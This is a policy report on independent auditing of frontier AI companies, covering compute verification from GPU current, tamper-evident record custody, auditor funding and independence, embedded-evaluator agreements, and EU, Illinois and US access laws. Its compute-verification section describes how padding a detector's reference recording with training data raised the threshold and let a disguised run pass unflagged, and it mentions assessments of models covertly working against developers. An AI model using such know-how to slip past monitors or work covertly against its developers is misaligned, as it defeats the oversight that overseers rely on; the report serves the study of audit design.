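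An auditor who doubts the company's own usage records needs an independent measurement, perhaps from sensors on the power supply. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one Nvidia H200 chip with a small, 168-million-parameter model. Kimpson recorded the chip's electric current during permitted work, such as answering prompts or sitting idle, and then had software flag anything that looked different. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a separate test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among normal work, usually within about three seconds.

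An outsider would need to control the reference recording as well as the sensor. Kimpson set the alarm threshold from a reference recording of 340 periods of permitted work, at the level that 5 per cent of them would exceed. Adding 18 periods of training to the recording raised the threshold into the range of training itself. The software then missed one disguised training run entirely. It also raised fewer false alarms than before, so an inspector would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

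This work is promising but at a very early stage. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts the disguise to the detector, and a data centre has thousands of chips running much larger models than those tested. Kimpson also summarises two other studies from 2026, whose detectors learned from examples. They identified training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, but detection fell to 48 and 43 per cent against some unfamiliar disguises. Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting technically difficult and expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take a company's claims about computing power on trust.

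### Four places to keep the records

None of these tools determines who should hold a company's ordinary records, such as its access logs, safety approvals and list of models. The four main arrangements differ in what the auditor can do if the company's copy is altered or missing.

| Arrangement | If somebody alters a record | If the company's copy disappears | What a thief could take from the outside holder |
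|---|---|---|---|
| The company keeps the records under a legal duty | The auditor may not notice | The company has broken the law, but the evidence is gone | Nothing |
| An outside body keeps only hashes | The auditor can detect it | The auditor knows that something is missing but can't recover it | Hashes |
| A third party keeps copies in escrow | The auditor can compare the copies | The auditor can use the third party's copy | One or more companies' records |
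| A regulator keeps an archive | The regulator can compare the copies | The regulator has its own copy | Many companies' records |

**Company storage** costs least and keeps trade secrets inside the company. A legal duty to retain records gives staff a reason not to delete them and lets a court punish a company that does. But someone first has to notice the deletion, and the company's managers usually control the systems that would show it. Company storage best suits honest companies that might otherwise discard old files to save space.

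If the outside body held only hashes, it would need very little storage. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so a year of hourly hashes comes to about 280 kilobytes. A hash reveals almost nothing about a long document, but if an entry is as predictable as a name and a date, somebody could hash every likely combination until one matched. Companies can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

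Hashes can't restore a lost record. A company with something to hide could delete the log and blame a failed disk, and the auditor would know only that a log had existed. Hashes held by an outside party therefore work best alongside a legal duty to keep the records.

Software customers have used escrow for decades, with a third party holding the source code in case the supplier goes out of business. A custodian for AI records could hold encrypted copies while a separate body held the key, so a thief would have to break into both. The auditor would need to open a random sample periodically, because the custodian couldn't read the files to check that the company had deposited real records.

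The custodian would need checking too. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that when a third party's platform holds a company's records, the company's auditor ordinarily asks for a report on that platform's controls. The custodian would also have to answer the auditor directly, or the arrangement could fail as Wirecard's did.

**A regulator's archive.** A regulator can demand deposits by law, and its archive would survive a developer's collapse. The regulator could also compare several companies' records after an incident that affected them all. But it would need the staff to run the archive, and a developer with offices in several countries might have to deposit records with several regulators. The archive could also be hacked. In 2017 the SEC disclosed that hackers had broken into its system for company filings and might have traded on what they found.

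A regulator that waits for an incident before collecting evidence may be too late. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives an example in which a firm preserves its logs and the database its AI system draws on. The regulator, with only outside access, can save transcripts and the version name the system reports. It later learns that the developer has already updated the model. If the developer had deposited a hash of each version when it went into use, the regulator could at least have checked whether a model handed over later was the one involved in the incident.

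### Theft, secrets and privacy

Every extra copy of the records gives thieves another target, and auditors are already targets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole an access key for public AI models from a system that a researcher had accidentally left open to the internet. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR didn't notice at first, partly because its own tests regularly use a lot of computing.

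In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems repeatedly. During the same period, a flaw in a public website made a database of unpublished evaluation data accessible in principle. The database contained some sensitive model data by mistake. An outside security researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. METR believes the attackers took no sensitive information in either incident.

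METR already had substantial protections. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists limits on which transcripts each researcher can open, restrictions on the software METR's computers can run, and automatic monitoring for unauthorised access. The incidents suggest that even a careful nonprofit would struggle to guard the full records of several AI companies, because those records would attract far more capable thieves.

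This is a good argument for limiting what leaves the company. An outside copy of the access log, the list of models and the dated safety approvals would be enough to check the claim about early use, and would reveal much less than source code or training methods. The weights can stay at the company, because a 32-byte hash is enough to show later whether a model is the same one, even if it has a trillion parameters and takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

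Another possibility is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement about private data is true without revealing the data. Brundage and colleagues think such proofs could eventually give auditors the benefits of deep access without exposing a company's secrets, but say the calculations are still too demanding to be practical at scale.

Logs of how people use AI systems contain private conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and longer if an incident needs further investigation. It also suggests restricting which customers can insist that a developer keep no data. Removing names before sending the logs elsewhere may not be enough to protect privacy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that attackers can sometimes still recover sensitive information from such data.

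Hashes also let a company delete a conversation when its retention period ends without breaking the rest of the chain, as long as it keeps the hash. The auditor can no longer read the conversation, but she can see that there was an entry and ask whether the company deleted it on schedule.

### Has any AI developer done this?

As of late November 2026, no leading AI developer appears to have put its internal records into independent custody. OpenAI kept the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack and let the investigators read them in its offices. Its later agreements with four outside organisations cover what assessors can see, and do not appear to give them custody of the company's logs.

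Google's enclave tests are the closest thing so far to independent custody, but they are designed to protect the model and the questions during a test. The enclave shuts down afterwards and leaves no archive for another auditor to examine. Outside assessors such as METR keep some results from their own tests, but not the developer's records. Cloud companies may hold useful logs, though they keep them for their own business rather than for auditors.

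Brundage and colleagues list tamper-evident logging across a company's whole infrastructure only at AAL-4. A developer could start much smaller, for example by keeping a hash chain for its model access log and sending the latest hash to two outside bodies every hour. The usual reasons for refusing outside custody hardly apply, because the technology is decades old and the hashes would reveal no trade secrets. Nobody could then secretly rewrite the log after an auditor had asked to see it, although an engineer whose test server kept no log would still go undetected.

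## Who chooses, pays and edits the auditor?

Independent custody would stop a company from secretly rewriting its logs, but an auditor still has to read and report on them, and one who wants the company to invite her back has a reason to be lenient. Factory audits recorded 8 per cent fewer violations when the supplier paid, but who paid was not random, so the cause is uncertain. In a randomised experiment in India, auditors reported much more accurately and plants polluted less when the plants no longer chose or paid their auditors.

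### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants that are likely to pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plants traditionally chose and paid these auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) worked with the regulator for two years to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system, while the rest continued to hire their own auditors.

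The new system differed from the old one in four ways.

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could not look for a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
3. Independent engineers back-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings by returning to the plant and measuring the same pollutant again.
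4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers' readings.

Back-checking 20 per cent of readings at random is enough to make regular cheating risky. If an auditor invents ten readings, the chance that the engineers repeat at least one of them is about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8^10).

The engineers also took measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers' readings put the figure at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if they had written down a passing number instead of measuring.

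Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to the new system having more honest auditors. In response, plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction compared with how widely pollution varies between plants. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters.

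The main limitation is that Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package. If back-checks accounted for most of the effect, a company could keep choosing its own auditor as long as somebody else checked a sample of the results. If the payment mattered most, back-checks might be an unnecessary expense. The accuracy bonuses began a year after the other changes, but comparing the two years can't isolate the effect of the bonuses, because auditors may also have learned from the first year that the back-checks were real.

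The Gujarat reforms would also be harder to apply to AI. Gujarat's engineers could check an auditor's reading by taking their own at the chimney, without relying on the plant's records. A second team checking an audit of an AI developer would often have to use the same company-held logs as the first team, and would repeat its mistake if someone had altered the logs. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors. Few organisations can assess a frontier model, so assigning auditors at random would keep sending the same organisations back to the same companies.

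### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to host embedded evaluators. He said they would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, Boise State Public Radio reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later.

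Employee-like access partly remedies selective disclosure, because employees come across things they did not know to ask for. An engineer might see a colleague mention an unfamiliar model in a chat channel, open the project's page and find that a team has been using it for weeks. An auditor who has to request each file by name would not find that project unless somebody told her.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published later that month, argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. It added that such tests cannot show whether a company's monitoring covers every place where staff use AI agents.

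The pledges left most of the terms open. In late September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. It included independent evaluation as one of its four measures but also left open how the evaluations should work.

### Anthropic's first embedded evaluator

Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025.

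The open letter on minimum conditions for embedded evaluators, which had more than 200 signatories by mid-October, says that evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. A joint business group would seem to break that rule.

An auditor's other work for a company can be a bigger problem than the audit fee. Suppose a consulting firm charges an AI company $2 million for an audit and earns $50 million from other work for it. If a harsh report put the whole relationship at risk, the firm could lose $52 million, 26 times the audit fee. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, an energy company, while auditing its accounts. According to the paper, Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset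 a valuable client.

Accenture is much larger than any of the nonprofits that assess AI models, so it could more easily afford to lose one customer. That gives it some protection against commercial pressure, although the managers who run the joint business may mind losing a customer more than shareholders would. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical. At the time, Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report it. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own funds.

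### Control over what evaluators publish

A month after the pledges, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) described a dispute over publication. Two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. One of these people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

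The companies were worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would make leaks less likely, but an employee who watches an evaluator also learns which records interest her, and can guess where she will look next. A ban on working for two companies could make a small evaluation organisation more dependent on the company that let it in, especially if the ban covered all its staff and not just those on site.

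Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. If Anthropic treats Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as new, Faculty will need Anthropic's permission to publish, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise.

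OpenAI said in October that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. In June, however, METR had needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the October position is an improvement if OpenAI applies it to every assessor.

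A company's right to comment on a report does the least harm, because the evaluator can ignore the comments. Anthropic had slightly more control over METR's recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5. It could edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. A right to redact lets a company remove evidence and leave a conclusion that readers can't check. This is a particular problem in AI, because the details a company considers most secret, such as how it trained a model, are often the ones that explain a risk. A right of approval is worse, because the company can block the whole report, and the evaluator may soften it in advance to avoid that.

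Companies can also ask assessors to delay publishing their findings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A short delay is reasonable if an assessor has found a way round a model's safeguards, because publishing it immediately would help attackers. But without a firm deadline, a company could release the model before the public learns about the problem.

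### What OpenAI agreed with four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes the company's arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four study AI models, and Goodfire specialises in their internal workings (interpretability). The table combines OpenAI's descriptions, many of which Mowshowitz quotes, with the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

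| | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Length | Not specified | Four months, with six staff | Six weeks from early December | Not specified |
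| Access | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and flagged behaviour | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Choice of staff to interview | Not specified | OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest names | OpenAI | Not specified |
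| Redaction | OpenAI can remove confidential information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Publication | Findings, after redaction | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

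Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR will be able to set its own priorities within the chosen run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle to a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

Transluce has given the fullest account of its terms. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Afterwards Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

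This last term gives readers information they rarely get from an audit. If a report says only that the assessors found no serious problem, readers can't tell whether OpenAI refused nine of ten requests. A list of refusals would let them judge that finding, but it would not include records that Transluce did not know about, and OpenAI could refuse a request for a good reason that it cannot publish.

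If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI over access or redactions, it can take the dispute to executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report, so OpenAI's managers can't hide a finding from the foundation's board by calling it confidential, although they can still keep it from the public.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had overlooked deception in that model, it could tell the committee but not publish the result. Developers use these models before anyone outside can test them, so the public has no other independent source of information about the models.

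### What Apollo can publish from conversations

Employees may know about problems that nobody wrote down, but Apollo cannot always publish what they tell it. OpenAI decides which employees may talk to the assessors. According to Boise State Public Radio, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches the assessors.

Apollo can publish information from an authorised conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

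Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team started using a model two weeks before its safety review ended. Apollo could look for the first query in the server's access log. If the log confirmed her account, Apollo could publish the finding, subject to redaction. If the server had no log, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could not publish the engineer's account, but its report could say that OpenAI had declined to attest to information from a conversation and that Apollo therefore could not reach a firm conclusion.

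Under Apollo's rule, an employee's account that lacks independent proof can be published only as a statement from OpenAI. There is good reason to require support for what employees say, since they can be mistaken, repeat a rumour or know only part of a story, and a company can fairly complain if an auditor publishes gossip as a finding. Financial auditors also look for documents to support what staff tell them. But the usual remedy is to find a second source outside the company's control, or to publish the statement as one person's account.

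Apollo's right to report a refusal reduces the damage, because readers could draw their own conclusions if OpenAI refused to attest to something important, especially if it had attested to more flattering information. An engineer who wanted to report something serious would still have to trust that OpenAI would not identify her. If she was not on the approved list, she would also have to decide whether to approach Apollo at all.

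OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the list. It also said it has a process for giving statements on things assessors learn informally. How well this works will depend on how often and how quickly OpenAI agrees.

### Three dismissals

Before the November announcement, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. All three had worked closely with the outside team on the Hugging Face investigation, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the investigators.

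The three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its pledge. Another of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. In response to the November agreements, Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

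Neither side's account settles whether the dismissals were justified. Companies have to enforce confidentiality rules, and employees aren't entitled to share everything just because they believe they are helping an investigation. But Mowshowitz points out that the dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to outsiders whether or not OpenAI was right. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an assessor now have a strong reason to say less. A written rule protecting good-faith answers to assessors' questions would help by removing that uncertainty.

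### Have the agreements kept the promise?

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because the assessors are credible, the investigations are useful and nobody had forced OpenAI to allow them. The agreements also give assessors much more time than before. If Apollo's six staff work full time for four months, they will spend about 500 person-days at OpenAI, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

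The agreements fall short of what Altman promised, though. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The assessors have no access to Slack and need approval to speak to most staff, while an ordinary employee can read internal messages and talk to colleagues freely. OpenAI's announcement linked the work to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz took as a further sign of retreat.

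The scope of the assessments may matter even more than the assessors' access. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors will study how models behave and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors work. These questions are important, but an assessor could answer all of them without learning whether staff had used a model before its safety review. If an audit is a check against stated criteria, most of this work is closer to evaluation.

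OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, called the details of METR's assessment "extremely narrow", but thought the four projects were a reasonable first step towards something broader.

Goodfire's independence is open to a different objection. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire had declined. Turning down such an offer would show some independence, but people may still wonder whether Goodfire hopes for another.

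Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each assessor. Some variation is reasonable, since a group studying a model's internals needs different access from one reviewing test methods. But the different terms also mean that no assessor is checking another's results. In Gujarat, the auditors knew that an engineer might repeat any reading. OpenAI could copy this by, for example, asking Transluce to repeat a random sample of Apollo's checks.

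OpenAI replied to its critics that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The clearest test of that expectation will come in early 2027, when OpenAI and Transluce intend to start a second assessment of about eight weeks. It is supposed to include broader access and information on how test results affect decisions to release models, but the two organisations have not finalised the details.

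On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo considered its pilot too limited for a credible embedded assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, said that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, and its article doesn't make clear whether OpenAI reduced access after signing or Apollo had already accepted the limits. If OpenAI did reduce access, Apollo's right to explain the limits in public will be important, because readers of the final report would otherwise assume that it covered what the two sides had announced.

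### Who else could pay?

Having the audited company pay is the easiest arrangement to set up, and it puts the cost on the company that creates the risk. It does the most damage when the company also chooses the auditor and can decline to rehire it. A company that had to pay a fixed fee to an auditor that someone else assigned would have much less influence. Koivula and Tlaie also warn about less direct ties, such as an assessor owning shares in the company or hoping to work there later. These ties can remain even if someone else pays the fee.

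A pooled fund is the option most like the Gujarat experiment. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies each contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and that the fund select and pay the assessors. A company that spent $19 billion would contribute $9.5 million, and one that spent $100 billion would contribute $50 million. Even the smaller sum could pay for several AAL-2 audits, which Brundage and colleagues estimate would cost $1 million or more each.

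Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund and decide which assessors qualify. Assessors who worked with only one company would rotate after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start the fund by recruiting the first members and providing some of the money. This would get the fund running quickly, but companies that contribute voluntarily could threaten to leave after a harsh report. A company could also refuse to admit the assessor the fund had chosen. Plants in Gujarat could not do this because their audits were mandatory.

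Philanthropy already pays for much of the independent work on AI safety. It lets groups such as Transluce work without a fee from the company they assess, but Koivula and Tlaie call this funding unpredictable and too small to support a large system of assessments. Donors can have their own interests, such as shares in AI companies. Assessors may also need the company's help, as Transluce does for computing power and equipment.

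Assessors who take no fee still depend on the company to invite them back, so it can withdraw their access where it might otherwise withdraw a fee. The Hugging Face investigators were unpaid but still worried about deterring companies from inviting outsiders. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, similarly told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

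Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate inspections, because they pay if something goes wrong. Germany's TÜV inspection bodies grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs set up to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865. An insurer could offer an AI developer a lower premium for passing a credible assessment, but would lose money if it relied on a careless one.

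This works less well for the largest risks. If an insurer covers losses of up to $1 billion and an accident causes $100 billion of damage, the insurer bears only 1 per cent of the loss and has little reason to pay for an inspection that could prevent it. Insurers can also estimate the cost of boiler explosions because they are frequent and separate, whereas one AI failure could affect many customers at once. Koivula and Tlaie add that developers would have little reason to buy the insurance unless they were clearly liable for harm.

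A state can pay auditors from taxes, so they don't need to please a customer. But a government may still want its own AI companies to succeed, and may struggle to match the salaries they offer qualified people. Public money also doesn't guarantee enough access or time. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute had only three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6. However, a state can require companies by law to admit auditors and allow only accredited auditors to do the work.

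## Which laws give outsiders a right to the evidence?

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a developer to provide access to a general-purpose AI model, including its weights. Auditors in Illinois will get a narrower right of access in 2028. A bill in the US Congress would grant a broader right than Illinois, while the White House Accord creates no legal rights. None of the four expressly allows auditors to arrive unannounced or requires an independent body to hold a developer's internal records.

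### Six questions for four instruments

The European Union's rules are in Articles 91 and 92 of its AI Act and in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which sets out how the European Commission evaluates models. The state law is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. The bill in Congress is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the table gives its rules for the largest developers.

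| | EU AI Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Powers in force since 2 August 2026 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Bill in committee | Voluntary pledge |
| Who can demand evidence? | The Commission | The company's auditor | A licensed verifier, and federal officials | Nobody |
| What evidence? | Documents, source code, weights and hosting systems | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Materials, records, staff and systems | Not specified |
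| How much notice? | A request with a deadline | Not specified | Not specified, but officials can order extra assessments at any time | Not specified |
| Who keeps what, and for how long? | A non-EU developer's representative in the EU keeps technical documentation for 10 years | The company keeps the audit report while a model is in use, plus 5 years | The company and the verifier keep the report and supporting materials for at least 5 years | Not specified |
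| Who picks the auditor? | The Commission | The company | The company, from licensed verifiers | The company |
| What can follow a refusal? | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation | A fine of up to $1 million a day, and a court order | No legal penalty |

If a company with $20 billion in annual revenue refused access for 30 days, the largest possible fine would be about $600 million in the EU, $30 million under the FRONTIER Act and $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The Illinois fine is also less certain, because the law penalises failing to have the required audit but does not list refusing access to an auditor as a separate violation.

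### What the European Commission can order

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can require a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 (European Commission, *Article 92*). This power has applied since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 92*).

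The Commission's July regulation allows unusually deep access. The Commission can ask for the source code, the weights and the systems that host the model, and for permission to change the system's state during testing. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees can use. Sam Altman promised OpenAI's evaluators this level of access, but they did not get it.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the test. The developer would then know that the Commission was testing the model but not which questions the Commission had asked, so it could not train the next version on them. However, the Commission might need to inspect the hosting systems to confirm that the logging was off.

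The Commission chooses any outside experts, and the developer can only submit objections. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Automatic disqualification would exclude many of the most experienced candidates, since groups such as METR and Apollo Research have agreements with the companies they assess.

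The main weakness is that the developer gets advance notice, which gives it time to alter its logs if it wants to. A request for access has to include its purpose, its reasons and a deadline, and the developer can ask for more time. The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer beforehand to ask about internal testing and safeguards. This is a sensible way for the AI Office to learn what to request, but it also shows the developer what the AI Office is interested in.

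Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act do not provide for staff interviews or office visits. The Act also mainly covers models that a company places on the EU market, so it is unclear how far the Commission could investigate models that developers use only internally. With these powers alone, the Commission would struggle to check a claim that no employee used a model before its safety review. It could ask for the access logs, but it might have to accept the company's word that they were complete.

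A developer that refuses access risks a fine. The Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings, if it finds an apparent breach of the act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage.

### The EU's code of practice

NPR pointed out that the AI Act does not itself require developers to hire outside evaluators. Developers that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a suitable evaluator. The developer chooses the evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

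The code also asks developers to keep their safety documentation for at least 10 years, but they hold it themselves. A non-EU developer's representative in the EU keeps the developer's technical documentation, but the representative is not independent, because the developer appoints it and supplies the documents.

### What an Illinois auditor will be able to see

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year will have to hire an auditor annually.

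The auditor has to report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the section of the law that requires it to publish and follow a safety framework. The company writes the framework itself, so it can make compliance easier by keeping the framework vague. The framework must cover how the company reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally". If the framework bans all use before the review, an auditor can check for early use. If it bans only extensive use, an engineer who tries the model for an afternoon has probably not violated the framework.

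An auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for her work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. But the company can make her read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. If it uses these powers fully and somebody later alters a record, the auditor may have only her memory to compare it with.

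The Illinois General Assembly required companies to keep an unredacted copy of the audit report, but not the logs, emails and approvals behind it. A second auditor checking the 2028 audit in 2030 might find that the company had legally deleted most of the evidence.

State officials will not automatically see the full report either. The company has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the same version to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If either asks for access to the report, the company can still redact it. The company must describe and justify the redactions as far as confidentiality allows, but the law sets out no procedure for challenging them.

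The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The law does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business group like the one Anthropic runs with Accenture would disqualify an auditor. The law also does not restrict which auditor the company chooses the following year, so the company can replace one whose report it dislikes.

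Certain safety employees have more explicit protection when they report to the Attorney General than when they answer the auditor's questions. The law bans retaliation against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not list the auditor, although the state's general whistleblower law still applies.

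Even so, under the law the auditor no longer needs the company to volunteer for an audit, and the company breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so honest errors should escape punishment.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of audit. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue in that period would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much like the one in Illinois. Those with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures are adequate.

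The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the ordinary auditor would not need a licence. The licensed verifier would have the much harder job of deciding whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. Even with access to every log, the verifier would have to judge how to weigh a small chance of disaster against the benefits of a useful product.

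A verifier would have stronger rights than an Illinois auditor. The company would have to provide prompt access to staff and systems as well as records, and its security restrictions would have to be "narrowly tailored". The verifier would have to disclose any important limit on its access. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company could not rewrite the report before the government saw it. The company could redact the public version.

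Federal officials could also see the unredacted report and its supporting materials on request. Both the company and the verifier would have to keep these materials for at least five years. The verifier would therefore have copies that the company could not alter, which is closer to outside custody than anything in Illinois. But the copies would include only the evidence used in the report, so they would not reveal a log the company had never mentioned.

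The bill would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce an earlier finding, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat. But the bill does not require a different verifier, and a verifier that repeats its own assessment may repeat its mistakes. The power to order an assessment at any time is also not a power to arrive unannounced, since the company could learn of the order before anyone reached its offices.

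The company would choose and pay its verifier, and the bill tries to counter the resulting pressure through licensing. A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. It would have a defence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out, which would give it a reason to report problems in writing.

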